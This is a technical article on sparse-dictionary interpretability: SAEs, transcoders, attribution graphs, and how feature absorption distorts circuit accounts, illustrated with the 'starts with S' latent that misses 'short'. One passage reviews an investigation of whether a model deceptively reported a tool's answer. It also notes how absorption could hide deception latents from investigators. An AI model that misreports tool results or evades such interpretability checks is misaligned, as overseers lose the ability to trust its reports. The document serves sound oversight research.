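# Feature absorption, splitting and seed instability in sparse dictionaries, and their effect on circuit accounts of language models

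## How sparse dictionaries supply the parts of a circuit account

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. For language models, much of this work has two stages. Researchers first break the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of learned parts, called a dictionary. They then trace how the parts affect one another on the way to an output. The parts and connections behind a given behaviour are called a circuit. If the dictionary divides the activity in a way that doesn't match how the model works, the circuit will describe the wrong parts, even if researchers trace the connections carefully.

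### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

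The natural first candidate for a "part" is the neuron, a single unit inside an MLP. Neurons turn out to be a poor choice, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe as a network's representing more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept here means a property that the model itself represents, such as "this word starts with S". The working assumption is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, so that an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum

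$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of concept $j$ and $f_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Past that number some directions have to overlap, and a readout of one concept picks up a little of its neighbours.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, two concepts in one dimension. If the concepts are, for example, French text and program code, the activation is +1 for French alone, −1 for code alone and 0 for neither. A decoder that reads positive values as French and negative values as code is wrong only when both are present, because the two values cancel to 0, the same activation as for neither. If each concept appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear in one input in ten thousand. Superposition therefore causes few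 errors when concepts are rare. The decoder does need a nonlinear step, because the best linear readout recovers only half of each concept's variance, no matter how rare the concepts are.

The evidence from trained language models is less clear than in the toy case. In 2023 experiments on the Pythia models, described in the survey, Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. They took this as a sign of superposition, but did not try to show that there were more concepts than neurons.

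### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way of finding them without a list of concepts to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active units. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c.$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix $U$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets negative or small values to zero. The result $z$ is a list of coefficients, most of them zero, with one for each latent. A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary. Its row of $U$ decides when it fires, and its column of $D$, the decoder direction, is what it adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. (Much of the literature calls latents "features", which invites confusion with the concepts they are supposed to capture.)

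The researcher chooses a dictionary's width, which is its number of latents, so the width is not a count of the model's concepts. Published widths run to 16 million latents for GPT-4 activations and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the 34 million were live.

In its original form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients' sizes multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A penalty of this kind is needed because, when a dictionary has more latents than dimensions, there are usually infinitely many ways to write the same activation. The penalty selects ways that use few latents with small coefficients. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at one token position. If two latents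 fire at a position with coefficients 3 and 0.5, that position counts as 2 in the L0 average and adds $3.5\lambda$ to the penalty.

A larger $\lambda$ generally lowers L0 and worsens the reconstruction. Training can also reduce the penalty by shrinking coefficients without changing which latents fire. The TopK rule avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ latents with the highest encoder scores. In the example, $k = 1$ would keep only the latent with coefficient 3.

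Both versions of the training objective reward a short description of the activation, without reference to the model's own concepts. Researchers hope that the shortest description uses the same parts the model does.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one place in the model. To connect latents at different layers, an analyst has to follow effects through the MLPs in between, and an MLP's response to one latent depends on everything else in its input. A transcoder gets around this difficulty. It is a sparse network that takes in what an MLP takes in and learns to reproduce what the MLP puts out, so its latents can stand in for the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods report from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of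 that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains an analyst must follow. They trained versions with between 300,000 and 10 million latents on an 18-layer model. When the largest replaced every MLP, the resulting system agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts. (These were fairly hard prompts: the original model got them right, but with less than 80% confidence.)

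### From dictionary to circuit

A circuit analysis of this kind decomposes the activations into latents, labels the latents, connects them, and then validates the result. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG".

Decomposing means running the prompt and recording which latents fire, on the order of a hundred per token position. An analyst then gives each latent a label, such as "say DAG", based on the passages on which it fires most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Analysts often group several similar latents under one label and call the group a supernode.

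Latents are easy to label, but an analyst can learn little from a convincing label about whether the latent matches anything the model uses. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest on individual coordinates of BERT, an older language model, and found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of random collections of sentences.

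Connecting the latents produces an attribution graph, which is a circuit for one prompt. Its nodes are active latents and its edges are estimated linear effects. To make the effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The full graph can have millions of edges, so they prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. For the acronym, three main paths remain, running from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents that promote the right first letter in the right position, and on to "say DAG". "National" has almost no influence on the output. The team suspects that it contributes mainly by steering attention, which the graph does not explain because the attention patterns are frozen.

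Researchers validate a graph by pushing the real model's activations along a latent's direction and checking whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen et al. found general qualitative agreement across prompts, with some deviations.

### What the decomposition settles in advance

An edge is the source latent's coefficient multiplied by the fit between the source's decoder direction and the target's encoder row:

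$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \langle D_s, u_t \rangle \ \text{along the direct path.}$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, the source fires with coefficient 3 and has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and the target has encoder row (0.3, 0.4). The fit is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. (Attention heads supply further paths, including all the paths between different token positions, and the full edge adds these up.) The target's encoder score is the sum of its incoming edges, so the source contributes 1.5 to that score. As Shi and colleagues point out, this does not show that the source made the target fire, because the calculation starts from a target that is already active.

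The coefficient, the decoder direction and the encoder row all come from the dictionary. A latent that does not fire has coefficient 0, so every edge from it is 0 and it does not appear in the graph. A concept with no latent of its own cannot appear as a node. The decomposition therefore determines which latents can be nodes before the analyst begins to connect them. The only other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and a term for whatever the dictionary missed.

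That last term is the error node. Suppose the MLP's true output in the example was (2.0, 2.4). The latent supplies 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0). The graph represents the remainder as a node with outgoing edges (here 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the target) and no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches it stops there. Error nodes make the corrected system match the original model exactly on the prompt, so the match is not evidence for the mechanism in the graph. By Shi and colleagues' figures for the 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes.

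An error node contains only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The vector (1.8, 2.4) can also be written as 1.8 × (1, 0) plus 2.4 × (0, 1). A dictionary with those two latents would leave the same remainder and contribute the same total of 1.5 to the target, but the graph would show two labeled nodes instead of one, with edges of 0.54 and 0.96. Pushing the activation along any of the three directions would change the target's score by the amount the corresponding graph predicts, so this test could not distinguish the two accounts. The sparsity penalty favors the single latent, at 3 against 4.2 for the pair, but it would do so whether the model used one concept or two.

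### Three distortions

Researchers have documented three systematic ways a dictionary can divide activations badly. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept because a more specific latent carries the general latent's direction on those inputs, which lowers the sparsity penalty. In splitting, several narrower latents divide one concept among them. In seed instability, dictionaries trained on the same data from different random seeds contain different latents. Each can produce an upstream error, meaning an error in the dictionary that carries over uncorrected into the later steps of a circuit analysis.

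Such errors matter in practice because developers have used these methods to judge their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which a software tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem, but the model reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. Latents from an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model pointed to bugs and deception, so the investigators asked whether the model had meant to deceive. An attribution graph led them to a milder explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that an "ends in 91" latent from that computation outweighed the "ends in 92" latent active on the tool's result. The deception latents fired on tokens after the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted the corrected number without intending to deceive, and had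 then recognised its report as misleading.

The favourable half of that conclusion depends partly on the absence of a deception node before the answer. That absence is evidence only if a deception latent would have fired had the model been deceiving at that point, and under absorption a latent can fail to fire even when its concept is present. Anthropic also had evidence from outside the dictionary. A second model, trained to describe activations in words, associated the inserted answer with deception, and simulated user replies included "are you sure?". But both checks examined the text after 491, so they support the finding that the model recognised the discrepancy but provide little evidence about how it came to write the number.

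Anthropic's tools have since changed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, investigators looked for hidden reasoning mainly with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a short text description. They used the same tool in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. With this tool, analysts don't have to label latents, but Anthropic cautions that the descriptions can be hallucinations and does not treat them as reliable readouts of what the model is thinking.

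## A "starts with S" detector that does not fire on "short"

Spelling is a convenient way to test whether a concept is absent when its latent does not fire, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used spelling to examine dictionaries of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and introduced the term "absorption". Most of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

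### The gap in latent 6510

Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended on a new word, so the correct next token was that word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from this activation whether the word started with that letter. They trained it on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the latent whose encoder row was closest in direction to the probe. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple.

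The letter latent for S in the 16,000-latent dictionary at layer 3 with an L0 of 59 was latent 6510. It has an F1 score of 0.81 as a detector of words starting with S. (F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of a detector's firings that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of true cases it catches. A perfect detector scores 1.) None of the dictionaries matched the probes on this task. Letter latents in low-L0 dictionaries tended to be precise but miss many words, while those in high-L0 dictionaries caught most words but also fired on wrong ones.

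The word "short" suggests that latent 6510's misses are not just noise. The probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it, but 6510 does not fire. Latent 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so an analyst would label it as a detector for "short".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 also points partly along the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of 6510's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles.) But 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on the words that activate it, so the two latents add similar amounts of the S direction to the reconstruction.

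Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation to test whether the model depends on that component. They put the dictionary into the model, adding back the reconstruction error so that the output stayed the same, and set one latent at a time to zero. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Zeroing 1085 lowered this measure by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from 1085 and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect. Latent 1085 therefore affects the spelling answer mainly through its S component.

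An analyst could easily miss all this, because nothing in the passages used to label a latent points to the words it skips.

The same team also tried to change the letter that the model gave. They zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter. In the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, the edit worked fairly well on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce that pattern, since editing the main latent can't remove an S that another latent supplies, but the team did not trace the individual failures to absorption.

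### Why one merged latent costs less than two

The detector misses "short" because of the sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for whatever is specific to the word "short", where $s$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation for "short" is then $s + c$. The activation for another S word is $s$, if we ignore whatever is specific to that word.

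Suppose a dictionary has one latent for $s$ and one for $c$. It rebuilds "short" exactly with both coefficients at 1, which costs 2. Now keep the latent for $s$, but replace the latent for $c$ with a merged one whose decoder direction is

$$m = \frac{s + c}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The merged direction $m$ has length 1 and $s + c = \sqrt2\, m$, so this dictionary also rebuilds "short" exactly, with the merged latent at $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ and the $s$ latent at zero. On the other S words, both dictionaries use the $s$ latent alone, with a penalty of 1. Neither dictionary makes any reconstruction error, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower with the merged latent. The encoder can also keep the $s$ latent off on "short". With the row $s - c$, that latent gets a score of 1 on the input $s$ and 0 on $s + c$.

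This comparison is meaningful only if the decoder directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening every direction and shrinking its coefficient to match. Some SAEs prevent this by instead penalising each coefficient multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that both methods have the same optimal dictionaries, up to rescaling.

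In the example, $m$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $s$, much higher than the 0.12 of latent 1085. The gap makes sense if most of the activation for "short" has nothing to do with its first letter. With $s + 8c$ instead of $s + c$, separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of 9, while a merged latent incurs $\sqrt{65} \approx 8.06$ and has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with $s$. The saving grows from 0.59 to 0.94, which is nearly the whole penalty for firing the $s$ latent. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty most when the absorbing latent least resembles an S detector.

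The merged latent works only because "short" never occurs without its S. If $c$ sometimes appeared alone, representing it exactly in the second dictionary would require $\sqrt2\, m - s$, but coefficients cannot be negative. The best approximation would be $m$ with a coefficient of 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. In a hierarchy, the specific concept (the child) implies the general one (the parent), so this error never arises.

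### The proof and the toy experiments

Chanin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof by letting absorption vary continuously. A number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder row $s - \delta c$ and decoder direction $s$. The child latent has encoder row $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta s$. On "short" the coefficients are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

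$$(1-\delta)\,s + (c + \delta s) = s + c,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is, the average penalty is $p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$. It falls as $\delta$ rises, provided the child ever occurs.

The child's decoder direction in this proof grows longer as $\delta$ rises, so the sparsity penalty for full absorption on "short" is 1, compared with 1.41 in the worked example. With the direction scaled back to length 1, the penalty is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This also falls throughout, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion stands. However, the proof only compares dictionaries within one family. It doesn't rule out a better dictionary outside that family, and it doesn't show that training will reach full absorption.

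In a small experiment that addresses the last point, researchers generated activations from four concepts with orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of them. Concept 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then let concept 1 occur only together with concept 0, still in 5% of inputs. The latent for concept 0 stopped firing whenever concept 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for concept 1 became a combination of the two concepts. The latents for the two independent concepts stayed clean. With unit-length directions, full absorption at these rates lowers the average penalty for the pair from 0.30 to about 0.27. The reduction is modest, but no other term in the loss penalizes absorption.

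Real concepts vary in strength. When the team let the strength of concept 0 vary a little, they found a weaker form, partial absorption, in which the parent latent fires faintly to correct the child's contribution:

| Strength of parent concept | Strength of child concept | Coefficient of parent latent | Coefficient of child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
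| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction whenever it fires, and the parent latent adds whatever is still missing. At a parent strength of 0.75, nothing is missing, so the parent latent does not fire. Partial absorption also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present.

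Dropping the penalty on coefficients does not prevent absorption. A variant of the TopK SAE, trained on 12 concepts with an average of two active latents allowed per input, also showed clear absorption. Under this limit, a merged latent frees a slot that the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

### Counting absorptions

Chanin and colleagues used an absorption rate to measure how common the problem is. The calculation starts from the main latents for a letter. There may be several, because a dictionary can split a letter among latents. One layer-0 dictionary, for example, has separate latents for words with a small "l" and a capital "L". To find the main latents, they trained classifiers on only the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and added a latent to the main set if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

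They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent, taking a sample of 200 where a letter had more. For each such word they estimated the ablation effect of all the latents. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the runner-up's by at least 1.0. Finally,

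$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

If a probe got 1,000 S words right, the main latents missed 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 had one dominant absorbing latent, the absorption rate would be 6%. The researchers picked the thresholds by inspecting examples and reported that other values would have worked as well, such as anything from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect or nearly anything between 0 and 0.05 for the cosine.

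The absorption rate probably understates the problem. It leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. It also leaves out words on which a main latent still fires faintly, which the toy experiments suggest will happen when concepts vary in strength. The rate stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because, around layer 18, attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where the model will answer. From then on, ablating anything at the word's position has little effect on the answer, so the rate would be close to zero for any dictionary.

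In layers 0 to 17, absorption was more frequent in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear trend with depth. The team also found it in SAEs it had trained itself on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK versions for Llama. Every language-model SAE the team tested showed some absorption.

We would expect the trend with sparsity from the worked example, because training that favors sparsity more strongly also favors leaving a common latent off. Width plausibly matters because a wider dictionary has room for more latents like 1085 that respond to a single word, and each of these can absorb the word's first letter. An analyst can reduce absorption by choosing a dictionary with a higher L0, but its letter latents would then fire on more of the wrong words.

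Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, changed the measurement so that it works at every layer. They replaced ablation with projection. Each latent contributes its coefficient $z_i$ times the overlap between its decoder direction $D_i$ and the probe direction $p$. When the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the activation contains, the score for that word is

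$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, \langle D_i, p\rangle}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} z_i\, \langle D_i, p\rangle + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, \langle D_i, p\rangle}.$$

If the activation contains 10 units of the S direction, and the main latents supply 6 and other latents supply 2, the score is 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25. The score is 1 for a word like "short", where the main latent is off, and 0 for a word where the main latents supply all 10 units. The dictionary's score is the average over all words that the probe gets right. This version counts both partial and shared absorption, which the team had found in most of the absorption cases in some SAEs.

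It does not provide causal evidence, though, and it may overcount absorption. The formula has thresholds for counting a latent as absorbing, but the published settings leave them almost inactive: the minimum cosine is −1, the minimum share is 0, and the maximum number of absorbing latents is the size of the dictionary. Any latent with a positive overlap with the probe counts, even if they overlap only because thousands of directions are packed into one space. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a stricter measure alongside a fractional one, counting a word as fully absorbed only if the main latents are off and a single latent accounts for at least 40% of the projection. The paper applies the test to families of concepts as well as letters.

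Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and confirmed both trends. Absorption fell as L0 rose. It increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size. Reconstruction also improved with width, as did scores for how well a language model could describe individual latents. A developer who chose by those two measures would therefore pick a wider dictionary, which has more absorption.

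### Does training reach the optimum?

The worked example has two concepts and a dictionary that reaches its best possible state. Dorrell removes the restriction to two concepts. His result is a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. For two latents whose decoder directions have angle $\theta$ between them, it says that

$$-\cos\theta \ \text{ lies in the range of } \ \frac{z_2 - \bar z_2}{\lvert \min (z_2 - \bar z_2)\rvert} \ \text{ over inputs with } z_1 = 0,$$

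where $\bar z_2$ is the average coefficient of latent 2. Let latent 1 stand for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is also off, so $z_2$ is at its minimum and the fraction is exactly −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that the two latents have the same direction and are really one. An optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that fires only when another does. Absorption is a way out, because once the dog latent stops firing on labradors the two never fire together.

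Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents (about 14 million pairs), he found no violations on the kind of text the SAE had been trained on. He did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to be hierarchical pairs. This is good evidence that training pushes nested latents apart, so an analyst who finds no nested latents in a dictionary learns very little about whether the model has nested concepts. The result does not prove that the SAE is optimal, since a suboptimal dictionary can also satisfy the condition.

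Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can recover the true concepts if these are extremely rare. But their proof assumes that concepts occur independently and that, in the limit, an input contains only one, whereas "short" always contains at least two.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a rather different explanation in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study partial minima, states in which no change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone would reduce the loss, although changing both might. Their smallest example has two orthogonal concepts and two latents. One latent fires on both concepts and reconstructs each as the same equal mixture of the two, while the other latent is dead. This is a partial minimum with a loss of 1, although the loss would be 0 if each latent represented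 one concept.

They prove that a partial minimum of this kind exists for every division of the concepts among the latents that some encoder can produce and that gives at least one latent two or more concepts. They also prove, for hierarchies, that if an encoder can give one latent all the dog breeds, it can also give border collies their own latent and leave the "dog" latent with the remaining breeds, which is the pattern of absorption.

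If absorption lowers the loss, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof, a better optimiser will produce more of it, but if absorption is a place where training gets stuck, a better optimiser should produce less. The first explanation is better supported for the dictionaries in this section. In the four-concept experiment, the same training procedure found the right answer for independent concepts and the absorbed one for nested concepts, which looks more like an effect of the sparsity penalty than a failure of optimisation. The loss that Tang and colleagues analyse has no sparsity penalty, so their theorem by itself doesn't explain why absorption grows as dictionaries get sparser. Their theorem also doesn't show that training ends up in the partial minima it proves exist.

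Still, the optimum does not reliably predict what trained SAEs learn. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, arranging up to all of them in parent–child pairs. For two such concepts, the optimal dictionary provably has one latent for the parent and one for the merged direction. None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent by his definition, and none recovered the true concepts. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones and used directions that mostly matched nothing in particular. Another 3,300 runs with a training procedure that used less compute gave the same result.

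Plascencia's experiment used hard conditions. About eight concepts were present at once when none were nested, and a merge counted only if a latent lay very close to a combination of exactly two concepts. The experiment therefore doesn't cast doubt on the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in real dictionaries, which they established by ablation rather than theory. But it limits how far anyone can generalise from the two-concept case, and it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well with latents that don't match the underlying concepts.

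### Another meaning of "absorption"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a formula for when absorption should begin, but they use "absorption" to mean nearly the reverse process, in which the children disappear into the parent. In their model, each child concept has a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is specific to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. Several children can be present in one activation. The training loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its coefficient.

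If $k$ children are present, a dictionary with a latent for each of them rebuilds the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only a parent latent pays $\lambda$ once, but loses everything specific to the children, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is the cheaper option when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, that is, when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

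With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is at 0.5 for two children and at 0.33 for four. A single child has no boundary, because the parent-only dictionary uses just as many latents and also has an error. A token such as "short" is a single word, so the formula doesn't apply to the gap in latent 6510. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their theorem is about whether a dictionary contains a parent latent, and doesn't predict whether a latent will skip part of its concept.

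The formula matched simulated costs to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. This is mainly a check on the algebra, because the formula was derived from the same costs that the simulation compared. TopK SAEs trained on the artificial data are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

On a real model, Pythia-160m, the result was mixed. Before the experiment, the team registered a prediction about 50 families of nouns, such as a category with its members. They expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated boundary and how often one latent was the strongest across a family's members. The correlation was +0.41. They traced this mostly to family size. In a family of $K$ members, any latent is the strongest for one in $K$ by chance, so small families get high scores.

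They then developed a new measure, which compares how well decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. They settled the method before applying it to families they had not yet examined, and found correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This is a fair way to recover from a failed prediction, but the evidence is weaker than a successful first test would have been, particularly because the two layers use different definitions of the shared direction. In another test at layer 6, pushing the model along the parent direction changed its output exactly as much as pushing it along a child's direction, so the result doesn't show that the model uses a distinct parent concept.

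A design that reduces skipped words, as measured by Karvonen and colleagues, may not preserve child concepts in the sense used by Zhang and colleagues. An improvement in one absorption score is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### An error or an efficient code?

One could argue that latent 6510 is mislabeled rather than faulty. When it stays off on "short", the reconstruction still contains the S direction, because latent 1085 includes it. The accurate label for 6510 would then be "starts with S, except for words that have their own latent". Chanin and colleagues even suggest that absorption could be useful, because it leaves a mismatch between a latent's encoder and its decoder that researchers might use to discover which concepts are nested.

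The defence is right about the loss function but less convincing about efficiency in general, because counting active latents is only one way to measure description length. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) measures it in bits instead, and finds that a code with a proper hierarchy is always shorter than one with mutually exclusive latents, because it need not encode the child when the parent is absent. The difference can be small. At the rates of the four-concept experiment, with the parent present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, reporting which latents are on takes about 1.01 bits per input with full absorption and 0.99 with the hierarchical code. Reporting two overlapping latents separately, without regard to the hierarchy, would take 1.10. However, a sparsity penalty never rewards the hierarchical code. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*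 (2026) describes the hierarchy in terms of sets, where the inputs that activate the child should lie inside those that activate the parent. Keeping them there requires an extra active latent whenever the child is present.

A single probe direction in the model picks out S words in general, including "short". When Chanin and colleagues removed that direction from latent 1085, the latent's effect on the spelling disappeared. This suggests that the model represents the first letter of "short" much as it does that of any other S word, and that the exception exists only in the dictionary. This evidence comes from one word in one dictionary, but the absorption rate is based on a similar ablation test of thousands of other words.

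Only someone who already has a probe for the S direction can recover it by adding up latents, and they don't need the dictionary to find the concept. Absorption is an efficient code for reconstructing activations, but it is an error when the goal is to find which parts a model uses, and the error is hard to notice from the latents alone.

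## Circuits for words beginning with "E" that leave out the decisive part

An inactive latent has no edges, so the graph for "short" contains no "starts with S" node. The model still outputs "S", so some other node must supply the input that leads to that output. The example with the directions $s$ (for "starts with S") and $c$ (for whatever is specific to "short") shows which node it is.

### The right weight from the wrong source

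Add a later latent, "say S", whose encoder row is $s$, so that it reads only the first letter. On an ordinary S word, the "starts with S" latent fires at 1 and its edge to "say S" (coefficient times fit) is $1 \times \langle s, s\rangle = 1$. On "short", the merged latent fires at $\sqrt2$ along $m = (s+c)/\sqrt2$, and its edge is

$$\sqrt2 \times \langle m, s\rangle = \sqrt2 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt2} = 1.$$

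"Say S" receives the same total input in both cases, but on "short" the edge starts at a latent that an analyst would label "short".

The parent's and child's edges add up to the same total however complete the absorption is. In the dictionaries from Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent's edge is $1-\delta$ and the child's is $\delta$. In their toy experiment with varying strengths, the split at full strength was about 0.22 to 0.78, and an analyst who pruned the weaker edge would be left with only the "short" node. The source also doesn't have to look like an S detector. If the activation is $s + 8c$, the merged latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with $s$, but it fires at 8.06, and the edge is again 1. Latent 1085 has this profile.

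The dictionary in the example reconstructs the activation exactly, so the error node is zero and the graph shows no sign of a problem. Yet it wrongly suggests that the model has memorised the first letter of "short", when the model uses the same general concept as for any other S word. If the model had memorised the letter, removing $c$ from the activation would lower the input to "say S", but the input stays at 1. Removing $s$ lowers it to 0. The common check of ablating the whole merged latent removes both directions, so it gives 0 whether or not the model memorised the letter. To remove the directions separately, an analyst needs to know $s$, which the graph doesn't provide.

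### How averaging selects a circuit

The absorbing latent appears in a graph for a single prompt, but it can drop out of a circuit for a whole task. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used way of building such circuits from SAE latents. Its main test was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

They start from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect, the change in the score when the node takes the value it has on the other input and the rest of the input stays as it was:

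$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Running the model once for every latent would take too long, so they estimate the effect from gradients. They multiply the change in the node's value by the slope of the score, taken at ten points between the two values. They then average the estimates over many examples and keep the latents and error nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold.

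To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ captures, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node at its average. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 2.5, the faithfulness is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

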